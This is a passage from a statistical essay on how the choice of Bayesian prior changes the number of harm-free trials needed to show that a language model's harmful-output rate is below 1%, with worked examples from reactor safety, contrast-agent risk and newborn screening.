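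An evaluator could give 50% probability to p being exactly zero and spread the other 50% evenly between 0 and 1. The pass threshold would then be only 16, but the assumption is explicit, so a reviewer can ask for a reason to believe it. The experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that the reason would have to be strong. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, with the randomness in its answers switched off. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

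### Flat priors on powers of the rate

The flat prior on the odds has the highest threshold so far, 300 trials. A cautious evaluator can't settle the choice of scale by picking the one that requires the most trials, because no such scale exists. With a flat prior on p^c, where c is any positive number, the threshold rises without limit as c increases.

The slope of p^c is proportional to p^(c − 1), so a flat prior on p^c is a Beta(c, 1) prior on p. After n clean trials, the posterior is Beta(c, n + 1). The threshold is 298 clean trials for c = 1, the flat prior on p. It rises to 471 for c = 2, 625 for c = 3 and 1,558 for c = 10, and falls to 191 for c = 1/2 and 58 for c = 1/10. The prior probability that p is at most 1% is 0.01^c, so the model passes without any trials once c is below about 0.011.

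When c is a whole number, a flat prior on p^c is equivalent to starting with a flat prior on p and then seeing c − 1 harmful outputs. Brümmer (2011), in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio*, calls the two parameters of a beta prior *pseudo-counts* because they enter the calculation in the same way as real observations. A flat prior on p² is Beta(2, 1), which is what an evaluator with a flat prior on p would have after seeing one harmful output. A flat prior on p^10 is equivalent to having seen nine.

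These scales can describe real quantities. The square of p is the probability that two independent answers are both harmful, and the square root of p can arise from layers of protection. Suppose a harmful answer reaches the user only if two filters both miss it, and each does so independently with the same unknown probability q. Then p = q², and a flat prior on q is a flat prior on the square root of p, with a threshold of 191 trials. With ten such filters, the threshold is 58. With 100, the prior probability that p is at most 1% is 95.5%, so the evaluator needs no trials. This evaluator claims to know nothing about how well each filter works, and all the confidence comes from assuming that the filters fail independently.

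There is no most cautious scale in this family. For any fixed number of clean trials, the posterior mean is

c / (c + n + 1),

which approaches 1 as c grows. However long the clean test, some value of c makes it insufficient. There is no natural stopping point at the other end either, since the threshold falls to nothing as c approaches zero. An evaluator who settles on c = 1 needs a reason other than caution.

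An evaluator can also choose a small value of c by accident. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) considers someone who expects a rate of about one in 1,000 and picks a beta prior with that mean. If the pseudo-counts add up to ten, the prior is Beta(0.01, 9.99). Although ten observations are few compared with a typical test, intervals calculated from this prior contained the true rate only about 10% of the time, even when the true rate was exactly one in 1,000. Almost all of the prior probability lies much closer to zero than that. In the running example, this prior gives about 90% probability to rates below one in a million and 98% to rates of at most 1%. The model would again pass before its first trial, although the evaluator only meant that the rate was probably around 0.1%.

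### The prior that matches the classical bound

The classical benchmark of 299 clean trials lies between the thresholds for the rate and the odds, and it too corresponds to a flat prior. Define a new scale by

h = −ln(1 − p).

The probability of n clean trials is then e^(−nh). If the prior is flat on h, the posterior density is n e^(−nh), and the probability that h is below the value corresponding to p = 1% is

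1 − 0.99^n.

This probability reaches 95% when 0.99^n is at most 0.05, which is the classical condition. On the ordinary scale, the prior's density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), while that of the flat prior on the odds is proportional to 1/(1 − p)^2. Each factor of 1/(1 − p) raises the threshold by one, so the thresholds are 298, 299 and 300. At their thresholds, the three evaluators have the same posterior, Beta(1, 299).

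Tasche proves that the classical upper limit on a default rate equals the Bayesian one under this prior for any number of failures below n. He calls the prior conservative because its density increases with the default rate, but finds its effect quite moderate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the classical interval as essentially the flat-prior interval with the information in the prior removed, which for the upper limit means removing one trial without a failure.

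The match is not evidence that classical statistics has found the correct scale, because no single evaluator could hold the priors that correspond to both ends of the classical interval. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that these priors differ. The upper limit matches Beta(1, 0), the flat prior on ln(1 − p), and the lower limit matches Beta(0, 1), the flat prior on ln p without a floor.

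The choice of threshold also affects how often good models pass. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies a rule for treating a rate as practically zero after an unbroken run without events. With a tolerance of 1%, the run has to last 299 trials. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, which is within the tolerance, has only about a 22% chance of completing that run. Its chance would be 59% if the run were 105 trials and 74% if it were 59 trials. A developer therefore has an incentive to prefer the logarithmic scale even for a model that deserves to pass, although a lower threshold also lets through more models that don't.

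The choice of scale affects the estimate of p as well as the pass threshold, the number of clean trials needed to pass the model. An evaluator with a flat prior on ln p and a floor of one in a million passes the model after 59 clean trials, with a posterior mean of 0.18%. An evaluator with a flat prior on p needs 298, about five times as many, and still has a higher posterior mean, 0.33%. The table lists these figures for the main scales, with the posterior mean calculated at the pass threshold. For the two improper priors that give a usable posterior, which are flat on the odds of harm and on ln(1 − p), the prior probability is the limit as the range of the scale grows.

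| Flat prior on | Prior probability that p is at most 1% | Pass threshold | Posterior mean of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^10 | 10^−20 | 1,558 | 0.64% |
| p² | 0.01% | 471 | 0.42% |
| Odds of harm | 0 (limit) | 300 | 0.33% |
| ln(1 − p) | 0 (limit) | 299 | 0.33% |
| p | 1% | 298 | 0.33% |
| Square root of p | 10% | 191 | 0.26% |
| ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 105 | 0.23% |
| Log-odds, floor 1 in a million | 33% | 60 | 0.18% |
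| ln p, floor 1 in a million | 67% | 59 | 0.18% |
| Tenth root of p | 63% | 58 | 0.17% |
| 1/p or odds against harm, floor 1 in a million | 99.99% | 0 | 0.0014% |
| Log-odds, no floor | undefined | none | no usable posterior |

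## The same evaluation with harmful outputs found, or counted by conversation

The thresholds so far assume that every answer was harmless. Now suppose that k of the n answers are harmful, where 1 ≤ k < n. As in Wolpert's comparison, a flat prior on p then gives the posterior Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and a flat prior on the log-odds gives Beta(k, n − k) without needing a floor. A flat prior on p would give this second posterior if the evaluator deleted one harmful and one harmless answer from the test record. Deleting one harmless answer out of hundreds changes almost nothing, so switching from a flat prior on p to one on the log-odds has about the same effect as deleting one harmful answer. Switching to a flat prior on ln p, which gives Beta(k, n − k + 1), has exactly that effect.

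### Pass thresholds with harmful outputs

A standard identity turns these posteriors into sums that are easy to compute. With a flat prior on p, the posterior probability that p exceeds 1% equals the probability of getting at most k harmful outputs in n + 1 trials when the rate is exactly 1%. With a flat prior on the log-odds, it equals the probability of getting at most k − 1 in n − 1 trials. The pass threshold is the smallest n at which this probability is no more than 5%:

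| Harmful outputs | Threshold, flat on p | Threshold, flat on log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 | 300 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 627 | 474 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1,048 | 914 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1,692 | 1,569 | 1.08 |

The column for the log-odds nearly repeats the column for p, shifted by one harmful output. With two harmful outputs, the flat prior on the log-odds requires 474 trials, which is the 472 that the flat prior on p requires with one, plus the two deleted answers. A test of 400 trials with one harmful output falls between the two thresholds in the first row. The posterior probability that the model is tolerable is 91.0% with the flat prior on p and 98.2% with the flat prior on the log-odds, so the model fails under the first prior and passes under the second.

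*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) tabulates similar figures for nuclear reactor safety. It treats each run of a computer model as a trial, and a result outside the safety limits as a failure. Showing with 95% probability that at least 99% of runs would stay within the limits takes 297 runs with no failures, 472 with one or 626 with two. The paper's formula corresponds to a flat prior, and its figures are within one run of the exact thresholds.

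The classical method requires 473 trials with one harmful output, so its upper limit is close to the one from the flat prior on p. Its lower limit is closer to the one from the flat prior on the log-odds. Under the priors that *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* gives for the two limits, the upper limit comes from a Beta(k + 1, n − k) posterior and the lower from a Beta(k, n − k + 1) posterior. The posteriors for the two ends of a single "exact" interval therefore also differ by one harmful output.

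As k grows, the ratio of the thresholds approaches 1, but the gap between them only shrinks from 172 trials in the first row to 123 in the last, and eventually levels off at about 98. At a rate of 1%, one harmful output appears in every 100 trials on average, so allowing for one more takes roughly 100 more trials, however large k is.

### Why one harmful output removes the need for a floor

One harmful output multiplies the likelihood by p, which cancels the factor 1/p that gives the flat prior on ln p infinite weight near zero. A model with a harmful-output rate of one in a million has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful output in 300 trials, so rates that low have little posterior weight after a harmful output is found.

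The choice of floor has little effect once the test has found a harmful output. With exactly one, floors of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million give thresholds of 332, 302 and 299, and using no floor also gives 299. When the test found no harmful outputs, a floor of one in 1,000 required about three times as many trials as a floor of one in a million.

Confidence that comes mostly from the prior can fall sharply after one harmful answer. The evaluator with the floor of one in a million passes the model after 59 clean trials. If the next answer is harmful, that evaluator's probability that the model is tolerable drops from 95% to 45%. An evaluator with a flat prior on p would have been at 45% after the 59 clean trials alone.

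In *Statistics with improper posteriors*, Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018) defend using the log-odds prior without a floor even before any harmful output appears. They argue that an improper posterior still contains information, since each clean trial makes high rates less plausible relative to low ones. Updating it later also gives the same result as using all the data at once. After 200 clean trials and one harmful output, for example, the posterior is Beta(1, 200), which gives an 87% probability that the model is tolerable. Before the harmful output, their theory supports only conditional statements, such as the probability that p is at most 1% given that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. If a safety case requires an unconditional probability of 95%, the evaluator can't use those statements without also justifying the range, which means choosing a floor again.

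Brümmer considers it an advantage in forensic work that, under the log-odds prior, a match counts as evidence only after both outcomes have occurred. If everyone sampled, including the suspect and the perpetrator, has the same variant at a DNA site, a match there is not evidence in Brümmer's simplified model, because the site may not vary in that population at all. This protects the suspect in court, but in a safety case the same prior favours the language model, since a clean test leaves nearly all of the probability near a harmful-output rate of zero.

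### Few harmful outputs in a long test

Statisticians often say that the prior matters only when the sample is small. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* supports this in one sense. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) compares the log-odds prior with beta priors by the average distance that probability has to move to turn one posterior into the other. For the flat prior on p, and with fewer than half of the answers harmful, this distance lies between

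(n − 2k) / (n(n + 2)) and 1/n.

With one harmful output in 300 trials, both bounds are about 0.33 percentage points, and they shrink as the test gets longer.

However, the estimate shrinks too. The mean under the log-odds prior is k/n, so a distance of about 1/n is roughly 1/k of the estimate. That is 100% with one harmful output, 20% with five and 2% with 50. A sample is therefore small here if it contains few harmful outputs, however many trials it took to find them.

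If 30,000 trials produce one harmful output, the posterior mean is 0.0067% with a flat prior on the rate and 0.0033% with a flat prior on the log-odds, still a factor of two apart. This difference doesn't matter if the tolerable rate is 1%, because the model passes easily on both scales. But if the tolerable rate is one in 10,000, the model needs about 47,400 trials to pass on the rate scale and about 30,000 on the log-odds scale, so it passes only on the log-odds scale. Safety cases with strict limits on harm therefore can't rely on a long test to make the choice of scale irrelevant.

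An evaluator who finds a harmful output may want to extend the test instead of failing the model. Bayes' rule allows this, since the posterior depends only on k and n. With a flat prior on p, the evaluator could plan 298 trials and continue to 472 if exactly one answer is harmful. But the extension makes unsafe models more likely to pass. A model with a rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second. An evaluator who also wants a classical guarantee has to account for such extensions in the plan.

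### A flat prior on the rate per conversation

So far each trial has been one prompt and its answer. People usually send several prompts in a conversation, though, and an evaluator might prefer to be indifferent about the *conversation rate*, r, the probability that a conversation contains at least one harmful answer. If each conversation has m prompts and the answers are independent, then

r = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

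The slope of r with respect to p is m(1 − p)^(m − 1), so a flat prior on r is a Beta(1, m) prior on p. The calculation in *The Bayesian Way* implies that a flat prior on p becomes the same distribution after m − 1 clean trials. Moving the flat prior from the per-prompt rate to the per-conversation rate therefore has the same effect as adding m − 1 clean prompts to the evaluation without running them.

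With 100 prompts per conversation, the pass threshold falls from 298 clean prompts to 199. With 299 prompts per conversation, it falls to zero. The claim under test is still that at most 1% of answers are harmful. At a rate of exactly 1%, 63% of independent 100-prompt conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. A flat prior on r assigns 63% probability to conversation rates below 63%, and therefore to the model being tolerable, before any testing.

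The credit doesn't depend on how many harmful outputs the test finds. With 100 prompts per conversation, it lowers the threshold by 99 trials, from 472 to 373 if the test finds one harmful output and from 1,048 to 949 if it finds five.

An evaluator could also choose a smaller unit than the prompt. If an answer has s sentences, each independently harmful at the same rate, a flat prior on the rate per sentence is equivalent to a Beta(1, 1/s) prior on p. As s grows, this approaches the prior that matches the classical bound, and the threshold rises from 298 trials to 299, which is the most that a smaller unit can add. Choosing a unit larger than the prompt can reduce the threshold to zero.

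### Does deployment favour one unit?

Two OpenAI posts give reasons to evaluate whole conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. A later post on sensitive conversations adds that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. A grader who sees one answer at a time could miss harm that is clear from the whole conversation.

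These two reasons support testing whole conversations, and perhaps setting the tolerable rate per conversation, but they don't justify giving equal probability to equal intervals of r. Harmful outputs could also be counted by many other units, such as a user's month or a day of the model's traffic. If the model answers a million prompts a day, a flat prior on the probability of at least one harmful answer per day gives credit for 999,999 clean prompts. Few reviewers would accept that credit, and the credit for a 100-prompt conversation is no better justified. Conversations also vary in length, so a prior that is flat for conversations of ten prompts isn't flat for those of 100.

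The length of the test depends much more on the unit of the tolerable rate than on the unit of the prior. Suppose the safety case says that at most 1% of 100-prompt conversations may contain a harmful answer. If answers are independent, this limits p to about 0.01%. An evaluator with a flat prior on r then needs 298 clean conversations, or 29,800 prompts, and one with a flat prior on p needs 299 conversations. The choice of prior changes the test by one conversation, while setting the 1% limit per conversation instead of per prompt makes it about 100 times as long. The people who rely on the safety case can debate what rate of harm they would accept and in which unit, but they have no comparable way to decide where a prior should be flat.

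### Prompts that are not independent

The conversion from p to r assumes that the answers in a conversation are independent, which is often doubtful. A user who has talked a model into one harmful answer may easily get another. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova study a similar problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), where several test questions concern the same passage of text. They give each group of questions its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. In their small-sample simulations, only the Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should.

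The same model can describe harmful answers in conversations. Let p be the average rate over all prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between answers in the same conversation. The table shows how many clean 100-prompt conversations the evaluator needs to conclude that p is at most 1%:

| Correlation within a conversation | Conversation rate when p is 1% | Clean conversations, flat on r | Clean conversations, flat on p |
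|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 13 | 14 |
| Complete | 1% | 298 | 298 |

With complete correlation, either all the answers in a conversation are harmful or none are. The conversation rate then equals p, so the two priors are identical, and 100 prompts provide no more information than one. In every row, a flat prior on r reduces the number of conversations required by at most one, while the correlation changes that number from a handful to hundreds. Kaur's rough correction for similar prompts would require 33 conversations at a correlation of 0.1, because it adjusts for the variance in the number of harmful answers, not for the probability that there are none.

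Since the evaluator rarely knows the correlation, Bowyer and colleagues also put a prior on how strongly results vary between groups. A test with no harmful outputs can't show whether they tend to occur together, so the conclusion depends heavily on this second prior. With two or three harmful outputs, the evaluator could at least check whether they came from the same conversation.

Another problem, besides correlation, arises if safeguards weaken as a conversation continues. Suppose the harmful-output rate is 0.1% in the first 50 prompts and 3% in the next 50. The average is 1.55%, which is above the tolerable rate, yet a test of 298 opening prompts has a 74% chance of finding no harmful outputs. No choice of prior on the opening rate corrects this, because the test leaves out the later prompts, where most of the harmful outputs occur. The evaluator has to run conversations as long as those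 of real users and count the later answers too.

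## A contrast agent given to 167 patients without a reaction

Most of the evaluators so far claimed to know nothing about the rate before testing. Doctors who try a new treatment usually know more, because it replaces an older one with a long record. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed such a case in 1983, in an article that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls seminal. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make parts of the body clearer in images. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). An early report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction.

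The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk of a serious reaction. That limit is twelve times the old agent's risk, but it doesn't mean that the new agent is worse. The old agent has a 78% chance of causing no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback reworked the example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They started with the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1, which statisticians often use to express ignorance. The 95% upper bound comes close to zero as a shrinks, and it reaches 1.8% at a = 1, the flat prior on p. With fewer patients the range is wider:

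| Prior | Bound after 167 patients | After 20 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat on p | 1.8% | 13.3% | 23.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 1.1% | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.35% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis can't be objective if equally respectable priors give such different answers. They add that all these priors are unreasonable for a rare harm, because they are symmetric and so place half their probability on harm rates above 50%. No radiologist would think there is a 50% chance that a new contrast agent harms most patients.

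That is a fair objection to the priors as statements of belief, but the bounds differ because a smaller a puts the other half of the probability closer to zero. The probability placed on high risks affects the bounds as little here as in the language-model evaluation, and stopping the flat prior at 10% would leave its bound at 1.8%.

As with the gravitational-wave bursts, the flat prior gives implausibly little weight to low risks. Before any patient has received the new agent, it gives a 99.85% probability that the new agent is more dangerous than the old one. After the 167 patients, this probability is still 78%. A radiologist would need 1,995 patients without a reaction to be 95% confident that the new agent was no worse.

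### Fitting a prior to the old agent's record

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that uses what doctors know. They set its mean, which is the probability that the first patient has a reaction, to the old agent's reaction rate of 0.15%. They also suppose that the doctors are 95% sure the risk is below 0.75%, five times the old rate. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements and carries about as much weight as 28 earlier patients. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. When they keep the mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's weight from 1 patient to 5,000, the bound never exceeds 0.4%.

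However, Beta(0.042, 27.96) implies much more than the two judgements behind it. Half of its probability lies below a risk of about one in 700 million, and 66% lies below one in a million. Before anyone has tried the new agent, it also gives an 89% probability that the new agent is safer than the old one. Doctors who expect the two agents to be about equally risky would not agree with any of this.

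Other beta distributions also fit. Beta(0.22, 149) has nearly the same mean and the same 95% point, but gives a bound of 0.35%. Matching the mean may be wrong, because a small chance of a high risk can keep the mean far above the risk that doctors consider typical. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, builds informed priors around the median instead. If doctors think the new risk is equally likely to be above or below 0.15%, and keep the same 95% point, the prior is about Beta(0.83, 353) and the bound is 0.51%.

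The data can't correct a poor choice among these priors. If the new agent is exactly as dangerous as the old one, 78% of studies of this size will have no reactions. In those studies, a doctor who started from Beta(0.042, 27.96) will report a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, below the true risk of 0.15%. All three informed priors still give bounds far below 1.8%, so the old agent's record is worth using. But a reviewer should ask to see the whole prior, including how much of it lies near zero.

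### A newborn's positive test

A real case got Winkler and colleagues interested in such problems. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, had an experimental blood test for genetic metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 had correctly tested negative. Her parents wanted to know how likely she was to have a disorder, which depends on how often healthy babies test positive.

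No healthy baby had tested positive, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000, or 231 per million, for the false-positive rate. The disorder affects about four babies in a million, and the test detects nearly all of them. If 231 healthy babies per million also test positive, only 4 of the 235 positive results are correct, so Casey's probability of having the disorder is 1.7%. (The article reports 1.8%, slightly more than its inputs give.) Using a cautious upper limit for the false-positive rate therefore gives a low estimate of the danger to Casey, while assuming a rate of zero would make it certain that she has the disorder.

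After consulting medical experts, the three statisticians chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. The posterior mean is 1 in 14,000, or 71 per million, which raises Casey's probability to 5.3%. They use the mean because Bayes' rule requires the probability that the next healthy baby tests positive, which is the posterior mean. They conclude that it is better to be candid, by using all the available information and reporting the whole posterior, than to be conservative.

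Most of the change in Casey's case comes from using the mean instead of the upper limit, not from the experts' input. With a flat prior on the false-positive rate, the posterior mean gives 4.9%, almost the same answer as with the experts' input. The prior still matters, because a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior would give 84%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 answers from a language model for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each kind, and the ten limits add up to 10%. But since no answer contained any of the ten, the rule also gives a limit of 1% for all of them together. Drug regulators recommend the rule of three for estimating how common a side effect is when it never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific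 underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such side effects look more common than they are.

### The case for the flat prior

Someone without a usable record must decide whether to fall back on the flat prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. Kerman reports that they object to beta priors with either parameter below 1, especially close to zero, because in their examples such priors influence the posterior too much. The objection applies to every row of the table except the first, and to the informed prior for the contrast agent, whose first parameter is 0.042.

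In their 2009 article, Tuyl and colleagues also support the flat prior with an argument about prediction. After n trials with no events, the rule of three limits the average number of events in the next n trials to three. People sometimes apply the same limit to the actual number, which also varies by chance. With a flat prior and a large n, the next n trials contain no events with probability 1/2, one event with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability of at most three events is therefore 93.75%, and a 95% limit has to allow four. They propose this as a "Rule of Four". Classical prediction limits approach the same figures, which Tuyl and colleagues see as support for the flat prior over its rivals.

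Predictions of this kind are easier to judge than a curve. After 167 patients without a reaction, a flat prior gives a 50% chance that the next 167 will also have none, while Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives 99.3%. The 99.3% is clearly too confident for anyone who started with no information. But the 50% looks pessimistic to a doctor who knows the old agent's record, since 167 patients on the old agent would have a 78% chance of no reactions.

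The flat prior also gives bounds that are more reliable in repeated use. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, which deals with surveys that find no infected animals, warns that bounds from the Jeffreys prior can be correct considerably less often than stated. For the contrast agent, the Jeffreys bound is 1.1%. If the true risk were 1.2%, about 13% of studies with 167 patients would find no reaction and report a bound that is too low, although the error rate should be 5%. The flat prior's bound would be high enough in all of these studies.

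Logarithmic scales have caused similar trouble in comparisons between treatments. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* examines studies in which nobody in the treated group had the event. In a regression on the log scale, the coefficient can then move towards minus infinity, which corresponds to zero risk, and the resulting intervals are very narrow and close to zero. The article instead puts priors on the proportions themselves.

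None of this explains why equal intervals of p, rather than of some other scale, should have equal probability. Tuyl offered a partial answer in a 2013 seminar at the University of Newcastle, Australia. The interval he recommends, based on a flat prior, contains the values of p that make the data most probable. Rewriting p as odds or a logarithm doesn't change which values these are, so in that sense the interval doesn't depend on the scale. For a test with no harmful outputs, it runs from p = 0 up to some limit, whichever scale we use. But the limit depends on which interval has 95% of the probability, and Tuyl calculates that using the flat prior on p.

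In a 2016 seminar, Tuyl mentioned a different justification, due to Jeffreys, which starts from a finite population. If a pool contains 10,000 prompts, the number that draw a harmful answer could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Giving each of these numbers the same probability leads to the flat prior on p as the pool grows. Counting this way is a natural choice, but an evaluator could instead consider each factor of ten equally probable.

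Kerman replies that the flat prior is informative about rare events. With one event in 40 trials, it puts 73% of the posterior probability above the observed frequency of 2.5%, compared with 37% for the Haldane prior. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which puts close to half on each side however long the test is, provided it has found at least one event. With no events, the observed frequency is zero and all of the probability lies above it, so Kerman's argument doesn't settle the zero-event case, which Tuyl and colleagues were defending. In the running example, Kerman's prior would lower the pass threshold from 298 clean trials to 147.

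The flat prior also raises a difficulty when an evaluator distinguishes several kinds of harm. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends the defence of the flat prior to experiments with more than two outcomes, and finds a rival "overall objective" prior inadequate if some outcomes never occur. In the 2016 seminar, however, he accepted that the situation is different when relatively many outcomes have a count of zero. The example of the evaluator with ten kinds of harm shows why. Including a harmless answer, there are eleven possible outcomes, and a flat prior over their shares is equivalent to a Beta(10, 1) prior on the total harmful-output rate. This is the flat prior on p^10, which has a pass threshold of 1,558 clean trials. An evaluator who lists ten kinds of harm would therefore need more than five times as many trials as one who records only whether an answer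 is harmful.

### An earlier model as the old agent

For a new language model, the natural counterpart to the old contrast agent is the model it replaces. Suppose the earlier model's harmful-output rate was 0.5%, and the evaluator is 95% sure that the new rate is below 2.5%. If the evaluator treats 0.5% as the prior mean, one beta distribution that fits requires about a dozen clean trials to pass, and another requires about 68. If 0.5% is the prior median, the requirement is about 160. All three are well below the 298 required under the flat prior, but the evaluator would have to justify the shape of the prior in the safety case, as well as the two percentages.

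*Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one, or a base model's results for a fine-tuned version. In a simulation of 11 models, this gave more accurate rankings after only a few trials of the updated versions. But an error that leaves a ranking unchanged can still matter in a safety case. An evaluator who starts with a flat prior and counts 298 clean answers from the old model at full weight would pass the new model without testing it.

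Published results show how much rates can change between versions. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 97.27% of single requests that violated the company's policies, and its successor, Opus 4.1, to 98.76%. The rate of answers that were not harmless therefore fell from 2.7% to 1.2%. The rate can also rise. *Section 8*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that this model gave harmless answers 97.84% of the time, 1.4 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6, so its rate of other answers was almost three times as high. An evaluator who assumed that a new model must be at least as safe as the last one would have been wrong here.

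The comparison is fair only if both rates come from the same kind of test. The Mythos evaluation added a category for illegal and controlled substances and split or merged others, so an older published figure might not cover the same requests. The settings should match too, because Opus 4.1 failed to give a harmless answer 1.55% of the time in its standard mode and 0.94% when it reasoned for longer. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's messages, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An old rate measured with those instructions would be a poor guide to a new model without them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that reliability depends on the user. If so, the old rate may not apply to a new model with different users.

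Two models can have similar overall results on the same tests but differ in how often they show particular behaviours. Anthropic judged the overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 to be about as low as in Opus 4.5, but also observed increases in some behaviours. An evaluator concerned with one kind of harm therefore needs the earlier model's rate for that kind.

The old model's rate is uncertain, unlike that of a contrast agent with years of use. Replacing it with a cautious upper limit would repeat the mistake in Casey's case, because making the old model look worse makes it easier for the new one to look like an improvement. The method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead accepts imprecise prior knowledge and reports a range of posteriors. An evaluator would need about 160 clean trials for all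 three priors fitted to the 0.5% rate above to support a pass.

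## Failure rates of reactor components and the Jeffreys prior

Engineers who assess a nuclear power plant need failure probabilities for many pumps, valves and switches, some of which have never failed. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, they combine these probabilities to estimate the probability of an accident. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on estimating the component probabilities and their uncertainty. With a standard prior, engineers don't have to defend a separate choice for each component.

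The handbook's lead author had already explained the appeal of such a default. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, expected people with various agendas to challenge any risk assessment, which makes a prior that claims no outside knowledge the easiest to defend. The best-known prior of this kind is the *Jeffreys prior*, which for a failure probability is Beta(1/2, 1/2). After x failures in n *demands*, the occasions on which the component had to work, the posterior is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2). Its mean gives the estimate

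(x + 0.5) / (n + 1).

The prior therefore has the same effect as observing half a failure in one extra demand. A component with no failures in n demands gets an estimated failure rate of 0.5/(n + 1) instead of zero.

Atwood used data on a standby system that pumps water into a boiling water reactor when the level is low. The system fails if it is out of service, if it doesn't start and the operators can't correct this, or if it stops too early and they can't correct that. The table applies three estimates to seven years of records:

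| Failure | Record | Observed frequency | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of service | 1 in 63 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Injection valve doesn't open | 1 in 59 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Doesn't start for another reason | 11 in 170 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Operators don't correct a failed start | 0 in 5 | 0% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Stops too early | 7 in 167 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
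| Operators don't correct an early stop | 2 in 3 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Whole system | | 4.3% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Operators corrected the failed start in all five cases that Atwood counted, so the observed rate of failed corrections is zero. Using that rate would treat failed starts as harmless, and five cases are far too few to justify that. Both priors replace the zero with a positive figure, but the two figures are quite different, and the estimate for the whole system depends noticeably on which prior the engineers choose.

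### Deriving the prior

Jeffreys proposed his general rule in 1946. It uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how well a trial can distinguish a rate from others close to it. Let x be 1 if the trial's output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The logarithm of the likelihood is

x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is

(x − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The Fisher information, I(p), is the average of this slope squared when the true rate is p. Since the average of (x − p)² is p(1 − p),

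I(p) = p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p))² = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

A test with n trials has n times as much information, but a constant factor makes no difference to a prior. Jeffreys's rule is to make the prior density proportional to the square root of the information:

p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2).

The Jeffreys prior for the rate p is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Among intervals of equal width, it gives more probability to those where a test can measure p more precisely. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.3 percentage points if the rate is 1%, and 1.6 if it is 50%. A test can therefore tell 1% from 2% much more easily than 50% from 51%.

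Atwood reaches the same prior by looking for a scale on which a test has about the same precision everywhere. That scale is

φ = arcsin √p,

the angle whose sine is the square root of p. Its slope is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), so a flat prior on φ is the Jeffreys prior. The angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees, and the tolerable rate of 1% lies at 5.7 degrees. Before any testing, the prior therefore gives a probability of 5.7/90, or 6.4%, that the model is tolerable.

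### Why the rule gives the same prior on every scale

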